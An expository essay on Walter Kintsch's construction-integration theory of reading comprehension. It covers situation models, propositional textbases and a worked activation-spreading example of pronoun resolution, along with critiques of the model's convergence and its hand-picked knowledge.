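# Situation Models and Understanding: Kintsch's Construction-Integration Theory, Its Evidence, and Its Bearing on Machines

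## What a situation model is

A situation model is the mental representation a reader or listener builds of the state of affairs a text describes, including who is where, what they are doing and why. It differs from a memory of the words and from a memory of what each sentence means. The psychologist Walter Kintsch and the linguist Teun van Dijk introduced the term in 1983. Kintsch's construction-integration theory, published in 1988, explains how a reader builds such a model.

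### Three levels of representation

Richter and Schnotz (2018), in *Textverstehen*, a German handbook article on text comprehension, illustrate the idea with two sentences that they take from the psychologists Clark and Haviland:

> Horace took the picnic supplies out of the trunk. The beer was warm.

A reader of these sentences briefly holds their surface code, which is the exact wording and syntax. Someone who had only the surface code could recite the text without understanding it, as a singer can memorize an aria in a language she does not speak. According to Graesser and Zwaan, people usually retain the surface code of only the clause they are processing.

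The textbase is the meaning of the sentences without their wording. "Out of the trunk Horace took the picnic supplies" has a different surface code from the original but the same textbase. The textbase also includes the few unstated links that the reader needs to connect the sentences. For example, the reader must infer that the beer is among the picnic supplies to connect the second sentence to the first. Psychologists call this a bridging inference.

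The situation model goes further. In it, a car is parked somewhere, the beer has been sitting in the closed trunk, and the heat in there explains why it is warm. The sun has probably been shining. The reader infers all this by combining the sentences with what she knows about cars, weather and beer. According to Richter and Schnotz, a reader with only a textbase would have a rudimentary grasp of what the sentences say but could not picture anything from them, whereas a reader with a situation model knows what the writer meant. Psychologists disagree about how many of these inferences people make unprompted in ordinary reading, and inferring that the sun was shining is much more optional than inferring that the beer was among the supplies.

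### Propositions, microstructure and macrostructure

To specify what a textbase contains, Kintsch and his colleagues broke meaning into propositions. A proposition consists of one predicate and one or more arguments. The predicate is a relation or property, which English may express as a verb, adjective, adverb or connective. The arguments are the things the predicate applies to, and an argument can itself be a proposition. By convention, concepts are written in capitals to distinguish them from words. "The judge sent the defendant to prison" becomes SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON). "The judge sent the defendant to prison because he had lied" becomes BECAUSE(LIE(DEFENDANT), SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON)).

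The picnic text comes out roughly as follows:

- P1: TAKE-OUT(HORACE, SUPPLIES, TRUNK)
- P2: FOR-PICNIC(SUPPLIES)
- P3: WARM(BEER)

P1 and P2 have argument overlap because both contain SUPPLIES. Propositions also overlap when one is an argument of the other. P3 overlaps with neither P1 nor P2. The bridging inference adds a fourth proposition, PART-OF(BEER, SUPPLIES), which shares BEER with P3 and SUPPLIES with P1 and P2, so all four form a connected network.

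*Toward a Model of Text Comprehension and Production* (1978) uses argument overlap to test whether a textbase is coherent. Kintsch and van Dijk admitted that overlap is neither necessary nor sufficient for coherence as linguists define it. They chose it because researchers can check it quickly and reliably, and because in many texts other kinds of connection tend to occur with it.

The individual propositions and their local links make up the microstructure of a text. Its macrostructure is the gist, a smaller set of more general propositions. Kintsch and van Dijk derived the macrostructure from the microstructure by three rules. Suppose the picnic story continues with Horace spreading a blanket, laying out bread, cheese and plums, eating, and packing up. Generalization replaces the bread, cheese and plums with FOOD. Construction replaces the series of actions with the larger event they are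 normally part of, HAVE(HORACE, PICNIC). Deletion drops any proposition that no later one depends on, so the warm beer disappears from the gist. But if Horace then drives back to town for ice, WARM(BEER) must stay, because the trip makes no sense without it.

The gist also depends on the reader's purpose. In one of Kintsch and van Dijk's examples, a person reads the stories of the *Decameron* to learn about women in fourteenth-century Italy and forms a different macrostructure from someone following the plot.

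### The 1978 model

Kintsch (1932–2023), a native of Timișoara in Romania, fled with his family near the end of the Second World War and settled in Austria, where he spent four years teaching several grades at once in a one-room country school, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Professor Emeritus Walter Kintsch passes away*. He took his doctorate at the University of Kansas in 1960 and moved in 1968 to Colorado, where he later directed the Institute of Cognitive Science for 21 years. His book *The Representation of Meaning in Memory* (1974) laid out the semantic structure of texts on which the 1978 paper builds. FABBS's *Walter Kintsch, PhD*, a memorial page from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, calls construction-integration the dominant psychological model of text comprehension. That judgment comes from a tribute, and Kintsch and Rawson mention two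 rival models of how readers form a microstructure.

The 1978 paper proposes that people read in cycles because working memory is too small to hold a whole text. The reader takes in a chunk of at most *n* propositions, links them by argument overlap, and carries *s* of them forward in a short-term buffer. When the next chunk arrives, she checks it for overlap with the buffer. If there is none, she searches everything she has read so far, and if that fails too, she makes an inference. With the picnic text and a buffer of one, the reader processes P1 and P2 together and keeps P1. When P3 arrives, BEER matches nothing in the buffer or in memory, so she adds the inference PART-OF(BEER, SUPPLIES).

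Checking for overlap takes almost no effort, unlike searching and making inferences. On this account, how hard a text is depends on the reader as well as the text. Kintsch and van Dijk cite preliminary simulations in which certain texts were easy for a simulated reader with a large buffer and large chunks but very difficult when both were small.

The model also predicts what people will remember. Each time a proposition takes part in a cycle, it has a probability *p* of entering long-term memory in a form the reader can later reproduce. A proposition that stays in the buffer through *k* cycles therefore has a recall probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 0.3, a proposition processed once has a 30 percent chance of recall, and one processed three times has a 66 percent chance. Earlier studies had found that people recall propositions high in a text's hierarchy, near its topic, two or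 three times as often as those at the bottom. Kintsch and van Dijk explained this by proposing that a sensible reader keeps well-connected propositions in the buffer, which gives them more chances to be stored. The evidence for this is weaker than the formula makes it look, because the researcher chooses *n*, *s*, *p* and the rule for filling the buffer to fit the recall data best.

Kintsch and van Dijk's model left out two things that matter for what came next. It started from a finished list of propositions, which a trained person had to write out by hand. It also left the reader's knowledge unexplained. The model specifies when a reader must make an inference and what the inference will be, but not how she makes it or what she has to know. Kintsch and van Dijk explained that no general theory of inference was in sight.

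### From the text to the situation

The 1978 model represents only the text: its propositions, the links between them, and its gist. According to Zwaan and Radvansky's *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* (1998), until the early 1980s many, if not most, cognitive psychologists thought of comprehension as constructing and retrieving a representation of the text itself. Two books published in 1983 changed this. In *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, van Dijk and Kintsch kept the textbase and added the situation model. They defined it, in a passage that Gernsbacher quotes, as the reader's mental representation of the people, actions, events, and overall situation that a text is about. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird independently reached a similar position in *Mental Models*.

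A story that Zwaan and Radvansky repeat from Samet and Schank shows why the textbase was not enough. Two fishmongers in a Danish town come to blows. Anders, the stronger, has a cousin in prison. Anders is twice the cousin's age and was living in Italy at the time of a conviction. His wife lost her bathing cap, and her car is double-parked. Each sentence connects to the one before, so the story would largely pass a check for argument overlap. It is still nonsense, because it doesn't describe a single situation.

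Another of their examples has the reverse problem. A news item opens with the politician Lamar Alexander trailing in the polls, then mentions "the former Tennessee governor," "he" and "a moderate candidate with new ideas." All four expressions refer to one man. A reader can find the overlap only if she already has Alexander in mind as a person and knows some things about him, including how he liked to present himself to voters. The 1978 model starts after the reader has worked this out, since whoever writes out the propositions has already decided who is who. The same is true of the judge and the defendant above, because the grammar doesn't settle which of them had lied.

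A person who reads about an event in the newspaper and a person who watches a report of it on television can come away with much the same understanding. This is much easier to explain if both have stored a representation of the event than if the reader has stored a text and the viewer has stored pictures.

### Situation models and schemas

A situation model represents a particular situation, such as lunch with K. at Chez Pierre on a certain day in October 1997. General knowledge of what usually happens is called a schema, or a script when it concerns a sequence of actions. The standard example is the restaurant script of Schank and Abelson (1977), which covers the people and props one expects in a restaurant and the usual order of events. Zwaan and Radvansky describe the difference between a schema and a situation model as the difference between a type and a token. Readers use schemas to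 build situation models, so the reader of a story about lunch at Chez Pierre knows there was a menu without being told.

Situation models are easy to confuse with schemas. Zwaan and Radvansky also argue that translators need situation models, and they give the example of a Dutch proverb that warns against selling the skin before shooting the bear. A good English translator would replace it with the proverb about counting chickens before they hatch. They say the two are equivalent at the level of the situation. But neither proverb describes a particular situation. They share a kind of mistake, which a schema would capture just as well.

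Some early theorists gave schemas a larger role. As Kintsch (2005) describes their view, a schema worked like a filter that let through only the inferences that fitted it. Readers turned out to be more flexible than that, and construction-integration was one of several attempts to explain this flexibility.

### Two uses of the term

Kintsch and Johnson-Laird agreed that readers represent the situation a text describes, but they had different ideas of what that representation is. Richter and Schnotz complain that people who use the terms "situation model" and "mental model" often overlook this difference.

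For Kintsch, a situation model is a network of propositions, like the textbase, but it also contains propositions from the reader's own knowledge. TAKE-OUT(HORACE, SUPPLIES, TRUNK) and HOT(TRUNK) are in the same network and have the same format. Richter and Schnotz see this uniformity as the strength of the approach, because it allows researchers to simulate exactly how text and knowledge combine.

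For Johnson-Laird, a mental model is an analogue of a situation, with parts that stand for the people and things in it and are related in corresponding ways. Johnson-Laird (1980), in *Mental Models in Cognitive Science*, explained the idea with a robot that his colleague Christopher Longuet-Higgins had built. The robot moves around a table and rings a bell whenever it reaches the edge, though it has no sensors for edges. As it travels, its main wheels drive two small wheels that shift a piece of sandpaper on its baseplate, so the small wheels' position on the paper always matches the robot's position on the table. The paper is thicker at its border, and when a small wheel rides up onto the thick part, it closes a circuit that rings the bell.

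A table setting shows how a network differs from an analogue. Suppose a text puts the fork to the left of the plate and the plate to the left of the knife. A network holds LEFT-OF(FORK, PLATE) and LEFT-OF(PLATE, KNIFE), and concluding that the fork is to the left of the knife requires a further rule about how "left of" behaves. An analogue has the three items in a row, so the answer can be read directly from their positions. But it is much less obvious how to represent spatially that Horace is annoyed about the beer.

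### What would count as evidence

By the late 1990s, many researchers treated constructing a coherent situation model as the same thing as understanding a text. This is a choice of definition, and by itself it does not help researchers decide whether a given reader has understood, because they cannot observe a situation model directly and have to infer it from what the reader does.

Some tests are too weak to show that a reader has built a situation model. Repeating the picnic sentences word for word takes only the surface code, and a decent paraphrase takes only the textbase. Even when asked why the beer was warm, a person could answer "it was in a hot car" from general knowledge of picnics, barely looking at the text. Changing the details would be a better test. If Horace had packed the beer in ice that morning, that answer would no longer be enough, and a reader who was keeping track of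 this picnic would wonder how long the drive had been or whether the ice had melted.

Such a test doesn't require the reader to be human, and Johnson-Laird, for one, wanted theories of the mind that a computer could in principle run. In *A Model Science*, a review of Johnson-Laird's 1983 book in the London Review of Books, George Miller wrote that the book's most immediate consequence for the study of cognition was that theorists would have to state their theories as procedures precise enough to turn into programs. If understanding a text is building a model of the situation it describes, we can ask what would show that a person or a machine has built one.

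## How construction and integration work

The 1978 model left it to the researcher to settle what each word meant and what each pronoun referred to. *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) tried to explain how a reader does this. It proposed that readers use crude rules that produce right and wrong interpretations together, and that a second process then removes the wrong ones. Most theories of the time instead assumed that readers use a schema and rules precise enough to pick the right interpretation straight away.

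### Smart rules and dumb rules

Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990), in *Sentence Memory*, distinguish "smart" rules from "dumb" ones. In their example sentence, a masked gunman robs a bank and a large amount of money disappears. A smart rule uses the context to give "bank" its financial meaning. A dumb rule makes a proposition for every meaning of "bank" the reader knows, so she briefly represents the gunman as robbing both a financial institution and a riverbank.

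Smart rules, which use context to choose a word's meaning, are hard to write. The rule for "bank" has to take account of money and gunmen, but it also has to work for a gunman who robs anglers beside a river, and in contexts its author did not foresee. Kintsch and colleagues argue that such rules must be very complex and are hard to keep working as contexts change. A dumb rule avoids this problem by ignoring context, but it produces a representation full of redundant, useless and contradictory items. Kintsch's idea was that the links among all these items contain enough information to determine which ones to keep.

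Kintsch (2005), in *An Overview of Top-Down and Bottom-Up Effects in Comprehension*, compares this with earlier revisions in psychology. In the 1940s Bruner and Postman tried to show that people see what they expect to see, but researchers soon adopted the milder view that expectations and sensations interact. Donald Broadbent first described attention as a filter that shuts out unattended channels, then concluded that it only weakens them. Kintsch thinks early schema theories made the same mistake about reading. In his view, fluent reading is closer to perception than to problem solving, and people reason their way to an interpretation only when ordinary comprehension breaks down.

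### Construction

In Kintsch's best-known example, "The lawyer discussed the case with the judge" is followed by "He said 'I shall send the defendant to prison.'" Grammatically, "he" could refer to either man. Any adult reader knows that it refers to the judge, and the theory has to explain how.

Construction begins by forming propositions. Since the rules are dumb, they form a set for each reading of the pronoun:

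- DISCUSS(LAWYER, JUDGE, CASE)
- SAY(LAWYER, SEND(LAWYER, DEFENDANT, PRISON))
- SEND(LAWYER, DEFENDANT, PRISON)
- SAY(JUDGE, SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON))
- SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON)

In practice the researcher still writes this list, as in 1978, but now deliberately includes wrong readings. Ferstl (1994), in *The Construction-Integration Model*, notes that the theory does not represent the reader's linguistic knowledge.

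The next step is association. Kintsch assumes that a reader's general knowledge forms a large network, the knowledge net, whose items are concepts and propositions. A link of strength *s*, between −1 and +1, joins each pair. Every item in the text retrieves a few of its neighbours in the net, and the probability that item *p* retrieves item *q* is

Pr(*q* | *p*) = *s*(*p*,*q*) / Σ *s*(*p*,*r*)

where the sum runs over all items *r* that have a positive link to *p*. Suppose BEER has just three positive links in someone's knowledge, to COLD at .8, to FOAM at .6 and to BARLEY at .2. The sum is 1.6, so on each draw BEER brings in COLD with probability .5, FOAM with .375 and BARLEY with .125. An item with a zero or negative link never comes up. Nothing else enters the formula. A story about a picnic and a story about a brewery have exactly the same effect on what BEER retrieves, which is why Kintsch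 wrote that construction "lacks guidance and intelligence".

Kintsch supposed that each text item retrieves about five to seven others. In the simulations that researchers actually run, according to Frank (2004), in *Computational modeling of discourse comprehension*, the number is usually between none and three. In the courtroom example four of the five propositions retrieve nothing. SEND(LAWYER, DEFENDANT, PRISON) has no neighbours because the reader knows nothing about lawyers sending defendants to prison. SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON) retrieves two items:

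- SENTENCE(JUDGE, DEFENDANT)
- IMPLY(SENTENCE(JUDGE, DEFENDANT), SEND(JUDGE, DEFENDANT, PRISON))

The second item is that when a judge sentences a defendant, he sends him to prison. Many criminal sentences don't involve prison, but a reader's knowledge can be rough. The person running the simulation picked both items by hand, which is a serious objection when one asks where the theory's knowledge comes from.

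Association may not supply everything the reader needs. If two sentences have no connection, she must find a bridging inference, as with the beer and the picnic supplies. Kintsch therefore allowed for a third step, inference, in which she searches her knowledge for the missing proposition. This step requires much more intelligence than the rest of construction. Frank reports that modellers have never implemented it, and that they usually ignore it and sometimes say that they skip it.

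The last step is to connect the items. Two propositions from the text get a positive link that is stronger the closer they are in the textbase, though Kintsch did not say exactly how to measure closeness. A link that involves an item from the knowledge net keeps the strength it has there. Propositions that exclude each other get a link of −1. The table below shows the connectivity matrix for the example, with the items numbered along the top in the same order as the rows.

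| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 DISCUSS | 0 | .9 | .7 | .9 | .7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 SAY(LAWYER) | .9 | 0 | .9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 SEND(LAWYER) | .7 | .9 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 SAY(JUDGE) | .9 | −1 | 0 | 0 | .9 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 SEND(JUDGE) | .7 | 0 | −1 | .9 | 0 | .5 | .5 |
| 6 SENTENCE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .5 | 0 | .5 |
| 7 IMPLY | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .5 | .5 | 0 |

Neighbouring text propositions have a link strength of .9, and DISCUSS has a weaker link of .7 to the two SEND propositions, which are one step further away. The lawyer's and judge's halves of the network differ only in the two knowledge items. Without those items, the network would be symmetrical and further processing could never favour one reading over the other.

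### Integration

Integration gives each item an activation. The items from the text share a total of 1 equally, so each of the five propositions starts at .2, and the two knowledge items start at 0. Integration then repeats a three-step cycle.

1. Spread the activation. Each item's new value is the sum of all the other items' activations, each multiplied by the strength of its link: *x*′(*p*) = Σ *x*(*q*) · *w*(*p*,*q*). This is the same as multiplying the list of activations by the connectivity matrix.
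2. Set any negative value to 0.
3. Normalise, which means dividing every value by the total so that they add up to 1 again.

The cycles stop when the average change in activation from one to the next falls below a small threshold, usually .001.

In the first cycle, the new value of DISCUSS, which is linked to all four other text propositions, is .2 × (.9 + .7 + .9 + .7) = .64. SAY(LAWYER) receives .2 × .9 from DISCUSS and .2 × .9 from SEND(LAWYER), and loses .2 × 1 to its rival SAY(JUDGE), which leaves .16. SAY(JUDGE) also comes to .16. Each SEND proposition comes to .2 × (.7 + .9 − 1) = .12. SENTENCE and IMPLY each receive .2 × .5 = .10 from SEND(JUDGE). No value is negative, so the second step changes nothing. Dividing each value by the total, 1.40, gives DISCUSS .457, each SAY proposition .114, each SEND proposition .086, and each knowledge item .071.

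After one cycle, SEND(LAWYER) and SEND(JUDGE) still have equal activation. Two knowledge items support only SEND(JUDGE), but they started at zero and so contributed nothing in the first cycle. In the second cycle, SEND(LAWYER) receives .457 × .7 from DISCUSS and .114 × .9 from SAY(LAWYER), and loses .086 through inhibition from SEND(JUDGE), which gives .337. SEND(JUDGE) has equal corresponding inputs, plus .071 × .5 from each of the two knowledge items, which gives .409. The total over all seven items is now 1.977, so after normalising, SEND(JUDGE) has .207 and SEND(LAWYER) has .171.

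In the third cycle, SAY(JUDGE) also becomes more active than SAY(LAWYER), because it receives activation from SEND(JUDGE), which is more active than SEND(LAWYER). The gap then widens. The lawyer's two propositions first fall to zero in the seventh cycle, regain a little activation in some later cycles, and finally stay at zero.

| | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | At rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
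| DISCUSS | .200 | .457 | .165 | .450 | .240 |
| SAY(LAWYER) | .200 | .114 | .189 | .084 | 0 |
| SEND(LAWYER) | .200 | .086 | .171 | .059 | 0 |
| SAY(JUDGE) | .200 | .114 | .189 | .108 | .261 |
| SEND(JUDGE) | .200 | .086 | .207 | .115 | .283 |
| SENTENCE | 0 | .071 | .040 | .092 | .108 |
| IMPLY | 0 | .071 | .040 | .092 | .108 |

The reader ends up with the proposition that the judge says he will send the defendant to prison, and also with the proposition that the judge is sentencing the defendant, which neither sentence states. The second proposition came from the reader's knowledge and survived integration, so it counts as an inference. In his later book, from 1998, Kintsch normalises the values so that the largest is 1, instead of making them add up to 1, which changes their scale but not their proportions.

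### Why the well-connected items win

At each cycle, an item's activation comes only from its neighbours, so an item with many strong links to active neighbours becomes more active and sends more activation back to them in the next cycle. For example, SENTENCE and IMPLY receive activation from SEND(JUDGE), return some of it, and pass some to each other. SEND(LAWYER) has no such group of mutually linked items around it.

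Normalising keeps the total activation at 1, so one group of items gains activation only when another loses it. Negative links intensify this competition, because the stronger SEND(JUDGE) becomes, the more it subtracts from SEND(LAWYER). In a connected network with only positive links, every item keeps at least a little activation once the network settles, however few links it has. Integration removes items completely when they are contradicted or have no connection to the part of the network that stays active.

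The lawyer's reading loses because nothing in the reader's knowledge supports it, not because the network contains a rule that lawyers cannot send people to prison. Likewise, nothing refutes the proposition about a robbed riverbank, but it has no links to money or gunmen, while the financial reading has many.

The starting activation can outweigh support from knowledge, though. Suppose activation begins only on DISCUSS and the lawyer's two propositions, a third each, as it might if the reader had just heard that the lawyer was about to speak. Then SAY(JUDGE) gets .300 from DISCUSS and loses .333 to its rival, and SEND(JUDGE) does worse. Both stay at zero, the knowledge items never receive any activation, and the network settles on the lawyer's propositions. So the same matrix has two resting states, and the starting activation determines which one the reader reaches. Whether this is a fault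 is debatable, since people do sometimes misunderstand a story and stick with their misreading.

Integration can choose only among the readings that construction has supplied. Ferstl shows this with the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell," which means "The horse that someone raced past the barn fell." When her network contains propositions for both readings of "raced", it settles on the correct one in eight cycles. Many people misread the sentence as "The horse raced past the barn and fell." Ferstl proposes that the unusual reading is no longer available to them when they reach the last word. Without the propositions for that reading, the network settles on a horse that raced and fell.

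### When the network does not settle

The table shows that activations do not always settle smoothly. DISCUSS goes from .200 to .457, down to .165 and up again to .450, because each cycle replaces an item's activation with what its neighbours send. When DISCUSS has a high activation and its neighbours have low ones, it sends out a lot and receives little, and in the next cycle the reverse happens.

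In Kintsch's example the swings die down, but Frank found that a small change to the weights is enough to keep them going forever. He lowered the links between DISCUSS and the two SEND propositions from .7 to .45, and the links between each SAY and its own SEND from .9 to .6. With these weights, SAY(LAWYER) and SAY(JUDGE) drop to 0 and .009 in the third cycle and jump to .274 and .293 in the fourth. After thirty cycles the network is still flipping between two states.

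With Frank's weights, the two SAY propositions rise and fall together. In one state both men announce that the defendant is going to prison, and in the other neither does. Frank points out that neither state makes sense. Alternating between the lawyer and the judge would have been easier to defend, since a reader might waver between those two interpretations. Frank also quotes Kintsch's claim that other weights in this example would change the final numbers but not their pattern, as long as positive links stayed positive, negative ones negative and zeros zero. Frank's weights meet this condition, so the claim is false.

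How often should we expect this? There are two separate things that can go wrong, and Frank reports a mathematical result on each.

The process may break down. If two items have a single link of −1 between them and no other links, and each starts at .5, the first step multiplies both to −.5, the second sets both to 0, and the third has to divide by zero. In 1992 Rodenhausen showed that this cannot happen if the matrix is symmetrical and each item's links add up to more than zero. The courtroom network and Frank's altered version both meet these conditions. When some item's links add up to less than zero, it is unclear what happens.

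The process may also never settle. For example, two items with a link of +.5 and starting values of .7 and .3 swap values at every cycle. Guha and Rossi (2001) used the eigenvalues of the matrix to work out when this occurs. An eigenvalue is the factor by which multiplication by the matrix stretches a pattern of activation that it otherwise leaves unchanged. With repeated multiplication, the pattern whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute size comes to dominate. If that eigenvalue is negative, the pattern reverses its sign every time, and the network flips back and forth. Guha and Rossi proved that a process that does not break down will converge if and only if this eigenvalue is positive, or, when several are tied for largest, all of them are positive. They also concluded that a matrix that fails to converge can be made for any number of items.

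Kintsch's example barely meets this criterion. The largest eigenvalue of his matrix is about 2.00 and the most negative is about −1.99. His simulated reader therefore identifies the judge by a margin of less than one percent, which is hard to see from the network itself. With Frank's weights the eigenvalues are about 1.7 and −1.9, and the criterion fails because the negative one is larger in magnitude.

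A simple repair is to link every item to itself with a weight of 1, so that it keeps its own activation and adds what it receives from its neighbours. This raises every eigenvalue by 1. Kintsch's 2.00 and −1.99 become 3.00 and −.99, and Frank's 1.7 and −1.9 become 2.7 and −.9, which removes the cause of the flipping in both networks. In Frank's simulation of the courtroom network with self-links, the judge's activation rises smoothly and the lawyer's falls smoothly.

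Studies have not treated self-links consistently. Frank, Koppen and colleagues point out in *World Knowledge in Computational Models of Discourse Comprehension* (2008) that Kintsch's 1988 paper has no self-links, his 1998 book does, and a 1992 paper of his uses their size to mark which propositions the text emphasizes. Other researchers have varied their weights to represent a reader's goal, strategy or age. The weights of other links differ as much between studies. One study uses only 0, 1 and 2, several use whole numbers from 0 to 5, and another uses −1, 0, 1, 2 and 10.

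Frank regards the convergence problem as technical, and he seems to be right. The theory doesn't depend on this particular algorithm, and a modeller who knows the criterion can check a matrix before trusting it. But Kintsch's assurance that the weights hardly matter doesn't hold up. A result from a single set of weights shows that the theory can produce the right interpretation, but it would be useful to know over what range of weights it does.

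### Whether there are two phases

Frank's more basic objection is to the claim that context does not affect construction. This objection would remain even if the algorithm were perfect.

"Bank" can also refer to a pile of snow, a store of donated blood or a row of switches, and each meaning is the right one in some story. If construction ignores context, it has to bring in all of them every time. The same holds for every other word and proposition, so the network becomes enormous, and integration must be powerful enough to pick out the few relevant items. But a process that powerful could presumably work directly on the reader's entire knowledge, which would make construction unnecessary. If context instead guides construction so that the network stays small, it is odd that construction brings in irrelevant items at all.

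Frank suggests a single process in which activation spreads from the words of the text into the whole knowledge net, at first without regard to context, and gradually concentrates on the paths that connect text, context and knowledge.

Kintsch's formula partly solves this problem. Retrieval is probabilistic and each item brings in only a handful of others, so the network never becomes enormous. But it will quite often leave out a rare meaning that the reader needs, and she must then rely on the inference step, the only part of the theory that no one has built. Perhaps people also read this way, moving quickly through common meanings and pausing at rare ones. If so, the theory leaves the hardest part of comprehension unexplained. The distinction between an early stage that ignores context and a later one that uses it doesn't depend on this argument, because experiments on the timing of word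 meanings test it directly.

### Texts longer than two sentences

A whole novel is too long to process in one matrix, so Kintsch keeps the idea of cycles from 1978. In each cycle, the reader takes in a word, phrase, clause or sentence, constructs a network for it, and integrates that network. The most highly activated propositions carry over into the next network, so researchers no longer need a separate rule for filling the short-term buffer. If the buffer holds two propositions, the reader of the courtroom text carries forward SEND(JUDGE) and SAY(JUDGE), and a following sentence such as "The defendant wept" connects to SEND(JUDGE) through DEFENDANT.

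(The cycles of reading and the cycles of integration are different things. Each sentence is one processing cycle, inside which activation may spread ten or twenty times.)

Ferstl's simulations show how the carried propositions affect the reading of the sentence "The janitor cleaned the room with the windows." People tend at first to take a phrase like "with the windows" as naming a tool, as in "cleaned the room with the broom." Ferstl put one of two sentences before it. The first introduces a room with plants and a room with windows, and the second introduces a lounge with plants and a room with windows. "With the windows" tells the reader which room the janitor cleaned when it follows the first sentence, but it is redundant after the second, which mentions only one room.

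Ferstl integrated the first sentence, carried its strongest propositions over, and then processed the second. The two simulations differ only in whether the plants are in a room or a lounge, and both end with the right interpretation. In the version with two rooms, the tool reading visibly begins to lose at cycle 6 and is gone after 20. In the version with one room and a lounge, it stays slightly ahead for the first half of the process, begins to lose at cycle 14 and is gone after 27. Ferstl adds that the theory does not equate a number of cycles with a reading time, and predicts only that one case should be easier than the other.

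A small buffer also implies that if another sentence comes between the two rooms and the janitor, the proposition about the rooms has probably dropped out of the buffer and cannot help right away. Ferstl uses this to explain an experiment by Rayner and colleagues, who placed such information either directly before the critical sentence or one sentence earlier. The placement affected the total time people spent on the phrase but not their first pass over it. The disadvantage of this explanation is that Ferstl has to assume how big the buffer is.

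Readers can evidently use information from much further back than the previous sentence. The 1978 model required an effortful search to retrieve it, yet people follow references to earlier chapters without any sense of effort. When Murray Glanzer and colleagues interrupted readers between sentences with an unrelated task, which should have emptied the buffer, the readers were slower on the next sentence but understood the text just as well.

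In 1995 Kintsch and Anders Ericsson, who studied expertise, proposed an explanation called long-term working memory. On their account, a skilled person stores new information in long-term memory in an organized form as she goes along, and keeps only a few cues to it in short-term memory. Each cue lets her retrieve the stored material in one step. Chess masters are the standard example. Hambrick (1998), summarizing Ericsson and Kintsch's article, gives an estimate that masters have access to as many as 100,000 familiar configurations of pieces.

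In a text, the propositions in the buffer are cues that retrieve the network built in earlier cycles. SEND(JUDGE) alone is enough to bring back the discussion, the case and the lawyer. An interrupted reader therefore loses only the moment it takes to pick up the cue again.

Kintsch, Patel and Ericsson, in *The Role of Long-term Working Memory in Text Comprehension*, say that long-term working memory is available only to experts in their own domain, and they treat text comprehension as a kind of expert performance. Most adults are expert readers of simple stories about everyday life but not of immunology papers, so when they read those papers they should be limited to the small buffer that the 1978 model describes. The explanation therefore predicts that how well someone follows a text depends greatly on their knowledge of its subject.

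Kellogg's *Long-term Working Memory in Text Production* tested the idea of long-term working memory in writing, with mixed results. Kellogg measured 80 college students' knowledge of baseball and their verbal ability, then had them write persuasive and narrative texts about the game. Knowledge helped, as the theory would suggest. Verbal ability also helped, independently of knowledge, and Kellogg concluded that this refuted one of the arguments for long-term working memory. Because the students were producing texts, the study bears only indirectly on the theory of comprehension.

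### A schema as one constraint among many

Kintsch used dumb rules instead of schemas to choose interpretations, but he still wanted schemas to play a role. A story about a restaurant brings the restaurant script to mind, and any theory has to let that script affect how the reader understands the story.

In construction-integration, words like "waiter" and "menu" retrieve the restaurant script from the knowledge net in the same way they retrieve any other item linked to them. The script is connected to so many propositions in the story that it becomes very active during integration. It then passes activation to the items it is connected with, while other items lose activation. As a result, the script controls much of the interpretation without any rule that gives it priority.

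Kintsch's example, first given in 1998, is an eight-sentence story about a woman whose trip to the grocery store puts her in a bad mood. After integration, no item in the representation is more active than the grocery-shopping script. The sentences are coherent only with bridging inferences, and the reader needs the script to make those inferences.

In Kintsch's simulation, the woman's bad mood remains part of the memory of the story, even though being annoyed is not part of the script for grocery shopping. The propositions about her annoyance are linked to the woman and to the things that annoyed her, so they belong to the same connected network as the shopping. They receive less activation than the script does, but nothing contradicts them, so they don't drop out. If the script were a filter, it would exclude her mood as irrelevant, and the reader would remember only a trip to the store.

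The script most strongly influences how the reader understands what comes next. Kintsch imagines a further sentence, "She was surprised by how much she had to pay." PAY immediately connects to the slot for paying in the grocery script. A reader could then say that the woman paid at the checkout for her groceries, although the sentence mentions neither. Ambiguous material will at first get the reading that fits the script. This bias is as strong as schema theorists had said, but later sentences can still overturn it if their propositions connect more strongly with another reading.

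## Where the theory's knowledge comes from

The simulation of the courtroom story arrives at the right man only because Kintsch put two propositions about sentencing into its network. Real readers bring their own knowledge to a text, and nobody has selected it to suit that text. Much of the support for construction-integration comes from simulations like this one, so it matters how the knowledge got into them.

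### What a simulation can show

A successful simulation shows that a mechanism can produce a certain interpretation, but not that readers use that mechanism, because a different one might give the same answer. For example, a crude rule that "he" refers to whichever person has the power to imprison people would also pick the judge. Researchers have therefore looked for closer matches with human behaviour by using an item's final activation to predict how likely people are to recall a proposition or recognize a sentence, and how quickly they name a word. They have often found good agreement.

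Frank and colleagues think this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They distinguish fixed parameters, which stay the same for every text, from free parameters, which the modeller sets for each one. In most construction-integration simulations, the link strengths are free parameters, and so is the choice of which facts the simulated reader knows, though less obviously. A modeller who can choose both for each text can get almost any result, so a match with human data may be due to those choices.

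### Knowledge picked by hand

Frank examines a simulation that Schmalhofer, McDaniel and Keefe published in 2002. In the simulated story, a film crew is preparing to shoot close-ups of an actress on the edge of a 14-storey roof when she suddenly falls. In one version, the next sentence is about her orphaned daughters suing the director and the studio. In the other, it is about the director talking to the cameraman and missing what happened. A reader can infer that the actress died only from the first version. In the simulation too, the proposition DEAD(ACTRESS) ended up highly active only after the sentence about the daughters.

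But the text never states that the actress died. The modellers added DEAD(ACTRESS), and nothing else, when they built the network for the opening sentence. Frank considers how the story might have continued differently. If the actress had left hospital after two weeks, the modellers would have had to add WOUNDED(ACTRESS). If the stunt coordinator had been pleased with her practice jump, they would have had to add some other proposition. Integration did contribute, since it raised the activation of DEAD(ACTRESS) after one sentence and not after the other. But the simulation doesn't explain how the idea of her death occurs to a reader.

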